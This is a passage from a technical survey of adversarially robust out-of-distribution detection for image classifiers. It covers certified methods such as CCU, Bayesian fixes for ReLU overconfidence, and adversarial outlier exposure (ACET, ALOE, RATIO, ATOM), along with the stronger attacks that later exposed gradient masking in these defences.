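Averaging over noise limits how fast these probabilities can change. The limit doesn't depend on the number of pixels, and it guarantees that the predicted label won't change within an $L_2$ radius of 0.156 on average and 0.39 at most. To get stronger guarantees, Chen, Dong and colleagues extended the classifier to noisy images and combined it with randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input. On CIFAR-10, the resulting classifier was 91.2% accurate on clean images. Its certified accuracy, the share of images whose predicted label is correct and guaranteed not to change within a given radius, was 82.2% at a radius of 0.25, 70.7% at 0.5 and 54.5% at 0.75. For comparison, changing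 every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by one level is an $L_2$ change of 0.22.

A cheaper approach trains a small classifier on the internal features of an existing diffusion model. Yagoda (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, reports that this gives meaningful robustness for little computation, though less than the best adversarially trained networks have. (The "detectors" in that paper locate objects in pictures and have nothing to do with outliers.)

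None of these figures measures outlier detection, and a certified label doesn't mean that an image is in-distribution. The softmax compares classes with each other, so adding the same amount to every class's error doesn't change the class probabilities. An image that the model denoises badly under every class can therefore still get a confident, stable label. Using the overall error as the score would avoid this, but that is a reconstruction score, with the weaknesses described above.

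The limit on how fast the probabilities change could still help detection, because it applies to outliers as well as normal images. A maximum certified radius of 0.39 implies that no class probability can rise by more than about 1.28 per unit of $L_2$ distance. If the classifier's confidence on an outlier were 30%, no attack within a radius of 0.25 could raise it above 62%. How much protection this gives depends on how low a diffusion classifier's confidence is on clean outliers, which the certified accuracy figures don't measure.

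## A density model that guarantees low confidence far from the data

Flows and diffusion models describe photographs well, but their density or error is hard to predict on inputs far from the training data. A short formula gives the density of a Gaussian mixture, which is a sum of bell-shaped densities, at any distance from the data, though the mixture describes photographs poorly. *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019) attached two such mixtures to an ordinary classifier. This gave the first proof that a neural network's confidence stays low over whole regions of outliers, and it addressed a flaw in nearly all standard classifiers, which can be highly confident far from the training data.

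### Why ReLU networks become more confident with distance

Most image classifiers are ReLU networks, which alternate linear layers with the rectified linear unit, a function that replaces negative values with zero. Hein and colleagues proved that for almost any input $x$, the probability such a network assigns to some class at $\alpha x$ approaches 100% as the factor $\alpha$ grows.

The proof relies on the network being piecewise affine. As long as no unit switches between zero and a positive value, each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The switching points divide the input space into finitely many regions. Each region is convex, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

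Now follow the ray $\alpha x$ outwards. Once the ray leaves a region it can't return, because convexity would then put the stretch in between inside the region too. There are only finitely many regions, so the ray must eventually enter one that extends to infinity and stay there. From that point on, the logits are

$$f_k(\alpha x)=\alpha\,\langle v_k,x\rangle+a_k,$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are the weights and the constant for class $k$ in that region. The logit with the largest slope pulls away from the others at a constant rate, and the softmax turns the growing gap into a confidence that approaches 100%. The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical weights in a region, which is nearly always true of a trained network. The word "almost" excludes directions in which two classes tie for the largest slope.

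For example, a classifier with a single input value $x$ and two classes might have logits $f_1(x)=1.5x$ and $f_2(x)=1-0.5x$ in its outermost region. The gap between them is $2x-1$, so the confidence in class 1 is 73% at $x=1$, 99.3% at $x=3$ and 99.9% at $x=4$, even if all the training data lies between $-2$ and $2$. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 1,000, as ODIN does, only moves these confidence levels about a thousand times farther out.

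A radial basis function network, by contrast, gives each of the $K$ classes a probability close to $1/K$ far from the training data, as Hein and colleagues showed. Each logit is a sum of bumps centred on the training points. Far from all of these points the bumps fade to zero, so the logits become nearly equal.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values can't exceed 1. Hein and colleagues tested how much this matters by multiplying random noise images by a growing factor until an ordinary classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN. After they clipped the pixel values to the permitted range, the classifier was still more than 95% confident on 98.7% to 99.9% of the images, depending on the dataset. With a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the values to the maximum, so the classifier was confident about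 mostly white images with coloured specks.

### Blending the classifier with a uniform guess

Meinke and Hein's method, Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), fits one Gaussian mixture to the normal images and another to outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images. Each mixture has 100 components:

$$p_{\text{in}}(x)=\sum_k a_k\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d(x,\mu_k)^2}{2\sigma_k^2}\Big),\qquad p_{\text{out}}(x)=\sum_l b_l\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d(x,\nu_l)^2}{2\theta_l^2}\Big).$$

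Here $\mu_k$ and $\nu_l$ are the centres, $\sigma_k$ and $\theta_l$ are the widths, and $a_k$ and $b_l$ are positive constants. The distance $d$ is a Mahalanobis distance computed on the pixels instead of the network's features.

The two densities determine how much weight the classifier's prediction gets. If $q_y(x)$ is the softmax probability of class $y$, CCU gives

$$p_y(x)=w(x)\,q_y(x)+\big(1-w(x)\big)\frac1K,\qquad w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)+\lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}.$$

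The constant $\lambda$ is the assumed ratio of outliers to normal inputs, which Meinke and Hein set to 1. Where the normal density is much higher than the outlier density, $w$ is close to 1 and CCU gives the classifier's own probabilities, and where it is much lower, every class gets about $1/K$. Blending doesn't change the order of the classes, so the trained classifier's predicted label and accuracy stay the same.

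Training fits the classifier and both mixtures together by maximum likelihood. With $N$ labelled normal images $(x_i,y_i)$ and $M$ outliers $z_j$, it maximizes

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big[\log p_{y_i}(x_i)+\log p(x_i)\big]+\frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_{j=1}^M\Big[\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\log p_k(z_j)+\log p(z_j)\Big],$$

where $p(x)$ is the combined density $\big(p_{\text{in}}(x)+\lambda p_{\text{out}}(x)\big)/(1+\lambda)$. Without the two density terms, and with $w$ fixed at 1, this is the objective of outlier exposure. After every update, the method also widens any outlier component that is less than twice as wide as the widest normal one. The proof depends on the outlier components being wider.

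### The bound on confidence

Let $r(x)=p_{\text{in}}(x)/p_{\text{out}}(x)$. A softmax probability is never above 1, so whatever the network does,

$$p_y(x)\le\frac1K\cdot\frac{1+K\,r(x)/\lambda}{1+r(x)/\lambda}\le\frac1K\Big(1+\frac{K-1}{\lambda}\,r(x)\Big).$$

It is therefore enough to show that $r(x)$ goes to zero far from the data. Each normal component decreases like $\exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)$ and each outlier component like $\exp(-d^2/2\theta^2)$. The outlier components are wider, so they decrease more slowly and dominate at a large enough distance, however the centres are arranged.

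For any $\epsilon>0$, Meinke and Hein's theorem gives a distance from the training data beyond which no class has a probability above $(1+\epsilon)/K$. This distance depends on the positions and widths of the components. It grows only with the square root of $\log(1/\epsilon)$, so a much smaller $\epsilon$ doesn't require a much larger distance.

A corollary covers a whole ball of radius $R$ around an input $x_0$. Inside the ball, no point can be closer to a normal centre than $d(x_0,\mu_k)-R$, or farther from an outlier centre than $d(x_0,\nu_l)+R$. Using the first distance (or zero, if it is negative) in every normal component and the second in every outlier component gives an upper bound on $r$:

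$$b(R)=\frac{\sum_k a_k\exp\!\big(-\max\{d(x_0,\mu_k)-R,\,0\}^2/2\sigma_k^2\big)}{\sum_l b_l\exp\!\big(-(d(x_0,\nu_l)+R)^2/2\theta_l^2\big)}.$$

Replacing $r(x)$ with $b(R)$ in the first bound above then gives an upper bound on the confidence everywhere in the ball. This bound is a certificate, and computing it requires only the distances from $x_0$ to the centres.

Suppose we use the earlier two-class network and each mixture has one component centred at 0, with width 1 for normal data and width 2 for outliers. With $\lambda=1$, the density ratio is $r(x)=2\exp(-3x^2/8)$.

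| $x$ | Network's confidence | Density ratio $r$ | Weight $w$ | Blended confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.37 | 0.58 | 63.4% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 0.068 | 0.064 | 53.2% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 0.0050 | 0.0049 | 50.2% |

The network becomes more confident with distance, but the blended confidence falls towards 50%.

If an attacker may move the input at $x=4$ by up to 0.5, the corollary uses the normal density at a distance of 3.5 and the outlier density at 4.5, which gives $b=0.055$ and a maximum confidence of 52.6%. The highest blended confidence the attacker can reach is 51.0%, at $x=3.5$. The bound is slightly loose because no single point is both 3.5 and 4.5 from the centre. At a radius of 1.5, the bound is 89.7%, but the attacker can reach only 57.8%. As the radius grows, the bound can therefore become too loose to be much use well before the attacker can reach high confidence.

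The blending is much sharper in high dimensions than in one. In $d$ dimensions, the factor of 2 in $r$ becomes $2^d$, and the exponent also tends to grow with $d$. A CIFAR image has 3,072 dimensions, so $r$ is usually enormous or tiny, and $w$ is usually close to 0 or 1.

### Attacks inside the certified balls

Meinke and Hein tested the guarantee on 200 images of uniform random noise. Around each one, they found the largest ball in which CCU's confidence provably stays at or below 1.1 times the uniform value, which is 11% with ten classes and 1.1% with a hundred. They then searched the same balls for inputs that other detectors would accept, using PGD with 500 steps and 50 random restarts. These are the AUROC figures in percent for telling real images from noise:

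| Detector | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 96.8 | 0.0 | 93.3 | 0.1 |
| ODIN | 98.8 | 0.0 | 93.5 | 0.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 100.0 | 0.0 | 94.3 | 0.0 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 96.6 | 0.0 | 36.6 | 0.2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 81.0 | 23.9 | 62.0 | 17.3 |
| Outlier exposure | 98.8 | 0.0 | 99.1 | 2.5 |
| Adversarial confidence training | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 95.8 |
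| CCU | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Monte Carlo dropout runs the network several times with random units switched off and uses the variance of the predictions as its score. Adversarial confidence training, a form of adversarial outlier exposure, was the only method besides CCU to do well on both datasets, but it doesn't guarantee low confidence far from the data.

The comparison favours CCU because CCU's certificate determined the shape and size of the balls. The balls are large enough that some altered images ended up far from the original noise. They could in principle contain real photographs, which a detector ought to accept, but Meinke and Hein checked and found no training or test image in any of them.

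CCU's 100% is the result of an attack, so it isn't guaranteed. The guaranteed AUROC assumes that the confidence reaches the proven limit in every ball. On CIFAR-10, that limit is 11%, and 5.29% of the real test images have a confidence below it, so the guaranteed AUROC is 94.71%. It is 98.70% for CIFAR-100 and 99.92% for SVHN. The CIFAR-10 result narrowly misses a guarantee for FPR at 95% TPR, because a threshold that accepts 95% of the real images has to be slightly below 11%, and the certificates don't rule out noise with a confidence of 11%.

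The guarantee reduces performance only slightly on unperturbed data. CCU's test error on CIFAR-10 was 5.8%, compared with 5.6% for an ordinary classifier. Its AUROC was 98.2% with SVHN outliers and 94.2% with CIFAR-100 outliers, about one point below outlier exposure in both cases.

### Where the guarantee ends

Uniform noise is easy to detect as an outlier. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained CCU with their own network and attacked both photographs and noise, changing each pixel value by up to 0.01. The normal data was CIFAR-10, and the table again shows AUROC in percent.

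| Outliers | CCU, no attack | CCU, attacked | Outlier exposure, attacked | Ordinary classifier, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 100.0 | 100.0 | 75.7 | 56.4 |
| LSUN classrooms | 99.3 | 38.2 | 20.0 | 13.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.0 | 23.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| SVHN | 97.1 | 14.8 | 3.7 | 10.6 |

CCU detected noise perfectly but did worse than guessing on every kind of photograph. It did somewhat better than outlier exposure, but probably not because of its density model. A close variant of outlier exposure, which penalizes the largest class probability and has no density model, reached 31.9% on CIFAR-100 and 25.7% on SVHN, both higher than CCU's scores. With handwritten digits as normal data and letters as outliers, an attack with radius 0.3 reduced CCU's AUROC from 92.9% to 3.1%, while an ordinary classifier had 31.4%.

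The two mixtures use only an image's distances to 200 centres. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so each normal centre represents about 500 of them on average and is probably close to a blurred average of pictures with similar colours. A photograph's distance from such a centre combines deviations in 3,072 directions, most of which describe texture, edges and lighting. A chimpanzee on grass and a dog on grass may be about equally far from the centre, because the features that distinguish the two animals contribute little to the total.

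Noise is different because it varies strongly in every direction, including those in which photographs hardly vary. The Mahalanobis distance magnifies differences in those directions, so noise ends up very far from every normal centre. House numbers are smooth, like most photographs, so their distance is not magnified in this way.

When the mixtures misclassify an outlier as a normal image, $w$ is close to 1 and CCU's confidence is that of the network. The network was trained with a method similar to outlier exposure, so it gives most clean outliers low confidence, but an attacker can raise that confidence in the usual way. The proof gives no useful guarantee here because it assumes the worst case for the network and relies entirely on the densities. Making the normal mixture narrower would exclude more outliers, but also more normal images. Predictions are almost uniform for 5.29% of CIFAR-10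 test images, which suggests that the density model already rejects some normal images.

Bitterwolf and colleagues also computed CCU's guaranteed AUROC at this radius, and it was 0% for all four kinds of outlier. For noise, they attribute this to a mismatch between the two ways of limiting a change. CCU's certificate covers an ellipsoid, which is long in directions where normal images vary a lot and short where they vary little. The limit on pixel changes describes a cube. To cover a cube of radius $\epsilon$ in $d$ dimensions, the standard conversion between the two distances requires a Mahalanobis radius of

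$$R=\epsilon\sqrt{d/\lambda_{\min}},$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest variance in any direction. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and $d=3{,}072$, the corners of the cube are 0.55 from its centre in ordinary $L_2$ distance. Dividing by the square root of a tiny variance makes this much larger. (Meinke and Hein keep every variance at or above a millionth of the largest, so the longest axis of the ellipsoid can be a thousand times the shortest.) The bound loosens quickly as $R$ grows, as in the one-dimensional example. Even for noise, it ended up above the highest confidence that CCU gave to any real test image.

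A better density model might separate photographs from one another, but the proof also requires control over the model's values far from the data. Meinke and Hein describe finding a model that does both as an open problem, since variational autoencoders and generative adversarial networks don't provide that control.

### Bayesian fixes for confidence far away

Another way to reduce confidence far from the data is to account for uncertainty about the network's weights. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set, and averages its predictions over that distribution. An ensemble similarly averages the predictions of a few separately trained networks.

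Averaging a few ReLU networks doesn't solve the problem. Far out along a ray, each network is almost certain of some class, so the average is effectively a vote. If all five networks in an ensemble choose the same class, the confidence is about 100%, and if they split three to two, it is about 60%. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, proved a more general result for ReLU classifiers, including ensembles and a common family of approximate Bayesian methods. Under mild conditions, several widely used measures of uncertainty, including the entropy of the average prediction and the variance between predictions, settle at a fixed level as one input feature grows without limit. A detector based on these measures therefore doesn't become steadily less certain as inputs move away from the training data.

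The fixed level can at least be below complete certainty. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analysed two-class networks with a Gaussian distribution over the weights. If the gap between the two logits has mean $m(x)$ and variance $v(x)$, the confidence is approximately

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-|z(x)|}},\qquad z(x)=\frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{1+\pi\,v(x)/8}}.$$

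Along a ray, the mean grows in proportion to the distance and the variance in proportion to the square of the distance, so the numerator and denominator of $z$ grow at the same rate and $z$ approaches a constant. For example, if the gap is $x$ times a single weight with mean 2 and standard deviation 2, the confidence approaches 83% instead of 100%. With a standard deviation of 10 it approaches 58%, but it is also only 58% at $x=1$, where the data may be and where the fixed-weight network has 88% confidence.

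Treating only the last layer this way is enough. The Laplace approximation can be applied without retraining, by fitting a Gaussian around the trained weights. Kristiadi and colleagues tested it on noise images with every value multiplied by 2,000. With CIFAR-10 as normal data, AUROC rose from 10.9% to 100%. But with MNIST, the last-layer version still averaged 99.9% confidence on the noise, and its AUROC was 9.6%. A version that covers all layers, which needs more computation, reached an AUROC of 97.3%. The theorem covers only two classes, and the MNIST result shows that its benefit may not carry over to ten.

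In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), the same researchers, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, removed the remaining overconfidence by adding a random function to the logits. This function is equivalent to infinitely many extra ReLU units spread over the input space. Its variance grows with the cube of the distance, so $z$ shrinks like one over the square root of the distance. They prove, within the approximations of their analysis, that the confidence then approaches $1/K$ for any number of classes.

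The added variance is negligible near the data, so the basic version barely changes the detection of ordinary outliers. An extended version also applies the idea to the network's internal features. When the researchers tuned this version with noise images and used CIFAR-10 as normal data, it reduced the average FPR at 95% TPR from 29.8% to 24.2% on five sets of unperturbed outliers.

The limit of $1/K$ matches CCU's first theorem, but these Bayesian results have no counterpart to CCU's corollary, which bounds the confidence in a ball around a particular image. The Bayesian results only describe what happens as an input moves towards infinity. An attacker who alters a photograph by 0.01 per pixel doesn't move it far enough from the data for them to apply.

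In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) tested the claim in several earlier papers that Bayesian neural networks are inherently robust. Relatively simple attacks broke the networks' label predictions and their detection of both adversarial examples and semantic shift, meaning inputs whose content differs from the training data. Networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally intensive sampling method for Bayesian inference, were also highly vulnerable. Feng and colleagues attributed the earlier claims partly to conceptual and experimental errors.

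## Training on perturbed outliers, and the stronger attacks that followed

The guarantees for density models and Bayesian networks don't cover small perturbations to photographs. Adversarial outlier exposure addresses these more directly by training the network on attacked outliers. ACET, ALOE, RATIO and ATOM, published between 2018 and 2020, all use this approach. In their original tests, these methods often had an AUROC above 80% under attack. Two later studies tested several of them with stronger attacks, and much of the apparent protection disappeared.

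### Four versions of the training objective

Most of these methods are special cases of one objective. With normal images $x$ of class $y$ and outliers $z$, training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon_{\text{in}}}-\log p_y(x')\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\max_{\|z'-z\|\le\epsilon_{\text{out}}}-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\log p_k(z')\Big].$$

PGD approximates each inner maximum, and the network then trains on the resulting images. If both radii are zero, the method is ordinary outlier exposure. If only $\epsilon_{\text{in}}$ is positive and there are no outliers, it is ordinary adversarial training.

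Hein and colleagues proposed the earliest of the four, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), which perturbs only the outliers. It is the "adversarial confidence training" that held up against attacked noise in the comparison with CCU. They trained on noise and penalized the logarithm of the largest class probability. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, found that penalty harder to optimize than the second term above, so they used that term instead. They kept the name ACET because uniform probabilities minimize both losses.

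ALOE, by Chen and colleagues, perturbs normal images and outliers within the same $L_\infty$ radius, 1/255 by default. RATIO, by Augustin and colleagues, also perturbs both but limits the $L_2$ size of the change. On CIFAR images, its radius is 1 for outliers and 0.25 or 0.5 for normal images. An $L_2$ change of 1 spread evenly over a CIFAR image moves each pixel value by about 4.6 on a 0-to-255 scale, but the attack may concentrate the change on a few pixels.

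*ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020), from the group that designed ALOE, gives the classifier an extra class, number $K+1$, for outliers. The network trains on unperturbed normal images and learns to put perturbed outliers in the extra class instead of spreading its probabilities evenly. The outlier loss becomes $-\log p_{K+1}(z')$, and the detection score is $-p_{K+1}(x)$.

The other new part of ATOM is its choice of outliers. During training with randomly chosen outliers, most of them soon received an outlier probability close to 1, so they had little left to teach the network. ATOM therefore selects new outliers before each pass through the training data:

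1. Draw 400,000 images at random from 80 Million Tiny Images.
2. Compute the outlier probability of each unperturbed image and sort the images from lowest to highest.
3. Skip a fraction $q$ of the list, and keep the next 100,000 images.
4. Train on these, with PGD applied to half of each batch.

The skipped images look the most like normal data. Some probably are normal data, because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are labelled subsets of the same web collection and removing duplicates doesn't catch everything. Chen and colleagues set $q$ to 0.125 for CIFAR-10, which skips 50,000 images, and to 0.5 for CIFAR-100, which skips 200,000.

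| Method | Perturbs normal images | Perturbs outliers | Norm and training radius | Target for outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACET, as Chen and colleagues trained it | no | yes | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | uniform probabilities |
| ALOE | yes | yes | $L_\infty$, 1/255 | uniform probabilities |
| RATIO | yes | yes | $L_2$, 0.25 or 0.5 (normal) and 1 (outliers) | uniform probabilities |
| ATOM | no | yes | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | an extra outlier class |

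A theorem in the ATOM paper supports the selection step in a simple setting. The normal data follows a single Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, and the detector accepts everything inside a ball. The pool of outliers contains a few useful ones just outside the normal data, many distant ones, and some normal data by mistake. A robust detector needs on the order of $d/\gamma^2$ normal examples without outliers but only $d/\gamma^4$ with selected ones, where $\gamma$ measures the margin between normal data and outliers. For $d=3{,}072$ and $\gamma=2.7$, that is about 420 examples without outliers and 58 with selected ones, ignoring constants. The theorem covers how much data a detector needs, but it does not guarantee that PGD finds the worst perturbation of a deep network, and the later attacks exploited that gap.

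### What the designers measured

The methods' designers reported these AUROC figures, in percent. The ALOE, ACET and ATOM rows that use an $L_\infty$ radius are averages over the same six outlier datasets.

| Method | Normal data | Inputs attacked | Radius | Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOE | CIFAR-10 | both | 1/255 | PGD, 10 steps | 98.3 | 91.3 |
| ALOE | CIFAR-100 | both | 1/255 | PGD, 10 steps | 83.7 | 61.2 |
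| RATIO (0.25) | CIFAR-10 | outliers | $L_2$, 1 | Auto-PGD, 100 steps, 5 restarts | 95.0 | 84.3 |
| RATIO (0.25) | CIFAR-100 | outliers | $L_2$, 1 | Auto-PGD, 100 steps, 5 restarts | 86.9 | 54.5 |
| ACET | CIFAR-10 | outliers | $L_2$, 1 | Auto-PGD, 100 steps, 5 restarts | 94.7 | 81.9 |
| ACET | CIFAR-10 | outliers | 8/255 | PGD, 40 steps | 97.7 | 78.1 |
| ACET | CIFAR-100 | outliers | 8/255 | PGD, 40 steps | 89.3 | 59.5 |
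| ATOM | CIFAR-10 | outliers | 8/255 | PGD, 40 steps | 99.2 | 88.9 |
| ATOM | CIFAR-100 | outliers | 8/255 | PGD, 40 steps | 93.1 | 88.0 |

Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. A restart repeats the attack from a new random point in the ball.

In the ALOE experiments on CIFAR-10, AUROC under attack was 25.1% with outlier exposure and 66.7% with adversarial training on normal images alone. Adding unperturbed outliers to the adversarial training raised it to 78.4%, and perturbing those outliers raised it to 91.3%. For ATOM, the perturbations mattered most: AUROC under attack was 1.2% without them and 68.6% without the selection of outliers.

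Augustin and colleagues found that training on perturbed outliers also makes the classifier more robust. ACET never trains on attacked normal images, but it labelled 52.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under an $L_2$ attack of size 0.5, compared with 0% for an ordinary classifier. RATIO reached 70.5% at its smaller training radius, and adversarial training at the same radius reached 65.0%. They argue that outlier training stops meaningless patterns from changing the network's confidence, and that this effect carries over to normal images.

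These papers already showed signs of trouble. When Chen and colleagues increased their attack from 40 steps to 100 and added five restarts, ATOM's AUROC on CIFAR-10 dropped from 88.9% to 83.8%, and ACET's on CIFAR-100 dropped from 59.5% to 48.8%. Because the extra steps and restarts lowered the scores this much, even the stronger attack probably hadn't found the worst case. Augustin and colleagues had difficulty training ACET. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the attack used in training seemed to stop working partway through, and the model was not robust. They switched to a smaller network, but that also failed on CIFAR-100, so they left ACET out of that comparison.

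### ATOM and ACET at a third of their training radius

Meinke and colleagues attacked the ATOM and ACET models that Chen and colleagues had published, perturbing the outliers within a radius of 0.01. This should have been an easy test, because both methods had trained at a radius of 8/255, or about 0.031. Every perturbation allowed at 0.01 is also allowed at 8/255, so any image that fools a detector at the smaller radius also counts as a success at the larger one. The table shows AUROC in percent.

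| Normal data | Outliers | ATOM, no attack | ATOM, attacked | ACET, no attack | ACET, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 93.7 | 14.4 | 91.2 | 80.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 99.6 | 8.6 | 95.3 | 87.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN classrooms | 99.7 | 40.0 | 98.9 | 95.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Smooth noise | 99.6 | 18.8 | 99.9 | 98.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 64.3 | 0.2 | 79.8 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 93.6 | 0.2 | 90.2 | 0.0 |
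| CIFAR-100 | LSUN classrooms | 97.5 | 9.3 | 96.0 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Smooth noise | 98.5 | 15.0 | 92.9 | 0.3 |

Three of the four models did worse than guessing on every kind of outlier. The exception, ACET on CIFAR-10, still scored at least 80.5%. This reverses the ranking in the ATOM paper, where ATOM beat ACET on CIFAR-10 by 11 points under attack.

Meinke and colleagues overstate the original claims by describing them as near perfect, but the drop is still very large. ATOM's average AUROC of 88.9% on CIFAR-10 covered six collections, including SVHN. Even with 100% on the other five, that average would require at least 33.6% on SVHN, and the new attack reduced the SVHN figure to 8.6% at less than a third of the radius. The average of 83.8% under the stronger attack in the ATOM paper conflicts less clearly with the new result, since it would allow an SVHN figure as low as 2.7%.

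Lower accuracy is a hint that a model was really robust, but not proof. The published ACET model for CIFAR-10 labelled 91.5% of clean images correctly, compared with 94.4% for an ordinary network of the same design. ATOM's accuracy was 95.2%, so it had apparently gained robustness without losing accuracy. Meinke and colleagues also retrained both methods, with a different network and a training radius of 0.01. The retrained ATOM model for CIFAR-100 kept an AUROC of 50.3% to 80.7% under attack on four kinds of outlier, but its accuracy was only 68.3%, about nine points below an ordinary classifier. The retrained ACET model for CIFAR-100 lost four points of accuracy, yet its AUROC under attack was at most 12.8% on the same four kinds of outlier.

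The retraining also gave inconsistent results, and some runs produced almost no robustness. Augustin and colleagues had similar difficulty with ACET. A single published model is therefore weak evidence about its training method, whether or not the model resists attacks.

### Zero gradients and how to get around them

Training on perturbed outliers favours a network whose score is flat around them. If the score is low and flat throughout the ball of allowed perturbations, the detector is robust. But the score can also be flat around the original outlier and rise steeply near the edge of the ball, and a simple attack fails in both cases.

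Suppose a single pixel has a value of 0.500 and the radius is 0.01. The score is 0 up to a pixel value of 0.508, then rises linearly to 0.8 at 0.510. The worst-case score is 0.8, but the gradient at the starting point is exactly zero. PGD moves by the sign of the gradient, so it stays at 0.500 however many steps it takes and returns a score of 0.

Exact zeros can arise in at least two ways. If every ReLU unit in one layer outputs zero, small changes to the image have no effect on anything after that layer. Rounding in the softmax can cause the same problem. When the logit of the outlier class exceeds the others by more than about 100, the other probabilities are too small for 32-bit floating-point numbers, so the computer stores them as zero.

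The same failure can occur during training. ATOM's training attack takes only five steps. If it can't move away from the original outlier, the network trains only on nearly unperturbed outliers, and the method becomes ordinary outlier exposure. The training loss still looks excellent, so the researcher gets no warning. This would explain why some runs of the same code produced a robust model and others did not, although neither Augustin and colleagues nor Meinke and colleagues tested this directly.

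A different starting point can solve the problem. In the one-pixel example, a random start has a 10% chance of landing on the slope, and at least one of five random starts does so 41% of the time. Images are harder. Random changes to thousands of pixels partly cancel each other, so a random start may leave the network's features almost where they were. Meinke and colleagues therefore combined several attacks and kept the highest score that any of them found for each outlier:

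- **Auto-PGD** ran for 500 steps with five random restarts.
- **PGD with momentum** ran for 200 steps from seven starting points. One was the outlier with its contrast reduced as far as the radius allowed, three were random points in the ball, and three were copies of the outlier with very faint noise. The step size began at 0.1, ten times the radius, and halved whenever a step failed to raise the score.
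- **Square Attack**, a random search, used 5,000 queries. It changes square patches of the image and keeps the changes that raise the score. It needs no gradient, and its large jumps can cross a flat region.

Transfer attacks can also get around a flat score, because their gradients come from a different model. They are usually weaker than direct attacks, so if transferred images fool a detector more often than a direct attack does, the direct attack must be failing. Azizmalayeri and colleagues compared the two attacks on ATD, their own defence, and the direct attack was stronger, as expected. They did not make this comparison for the other defences.

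A poorly chosen objective can also weaken an attack. Chen and colleagues attacked ACET by maximizing the outlier loss that the network trains on, the average of $-\log p_k$ over all classes, although the detector uses the largest probability as its score. Suppose there are ten classes. If nine have a probability of 11.1% each and the tenth has one in a million, the loss is 3.36. If one class has 50% and the others share the rest equally, the loss is only 2.67. Maximizing the loss therefore favors the first case, where confidence is barely above the minimum, over the second, where the detector might accept the outlier as in-distribution. This mismatch between loss and score may be one reason why ACET on CIFAR-100 looked better in their tests than it was, since a hundred classes allow more ways to raise the loss without raising the confidence. The mismatch can't explain ATOM's result, because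 the attack on ATOM lowered the outlier probability, which is the score ATOM uses.

### Attacks on both sides at 8/255

Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested a wider range of defences at 8/255, using PGD on the detection score itself. They averaged over eight collections of outliers, including handwritten digits, birds, flowers and household objects. PGD took 100 steps against ATOM and 10 against the other detectors, from one random starting point. With CIFAR-10 as normal data, AUROC in percent was as follows:

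| Detector | No attack | Normal images attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 99.5 | 13.6 | 49.5 | 0.0 |
| ALOE, MSP | 84.3 | 66.4 | 53.8 | 28.7 |
| ALOE, Mahalanobis | 82.7 | 36.9 | 47.9 | 13.2 |
| OSAD, OpenMax | 82.7 | 54.4 | 55.4 | 25.1 |
| HAT, OpenMax | 82.1 | 61.3 | 64.8 | 41.5 |
| ATOM | 98.3 | 15.6 | 44.7 | 6.7 |

OpenMax is a detection score that recalibrates the logits with a probability model fitted to each class. HAT is a form of adversarial training designed to lose less accuracy than the usual kind.

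The vision transformer was the best detector on clean images and the worst when the attack altered both groups. This is unsurprising because it has no defence, but it shows that performance on clean images is a poor guide to robustness.

ALOE's fall from 84.3% to 28.7% was measured at a radius of 8/255, with the model retrained for that radius. Its designers reported 91.3% at 1/255 with different outliers, and the retrained model was already 14 points worse before any attack, so the two results are compatible. The fall does show that ALOE's training scales poorly to larger perturbations. ALOE also did worse than HAT, which uses no outliers, when both groups were under attack.

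Meinke and colleagues found similar evidence about adversarial training. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier from a public benchmark, with no training on outliers, kept an AUROC of 75.3% to 85.7% when they attacked outliers at 0.01, far better than the published ATOM model at the same radius. But its accuracy was only 87.4%, and its AUROC on clean CIFAR-100 images was 82.7%, 11 points below ATOM's. In the RATIO experiments, by contrast, ordinary adversarial training reached at most 57.4% on CIFAR-10 at an $L_2$ radius of 1, while ACET and RATIO exceeded 80%. Neither re-evaluation included RATIO, and its designers attacked the confidence on outliers only with gradient-based methods, so those figures have been tested less than ATOM's.

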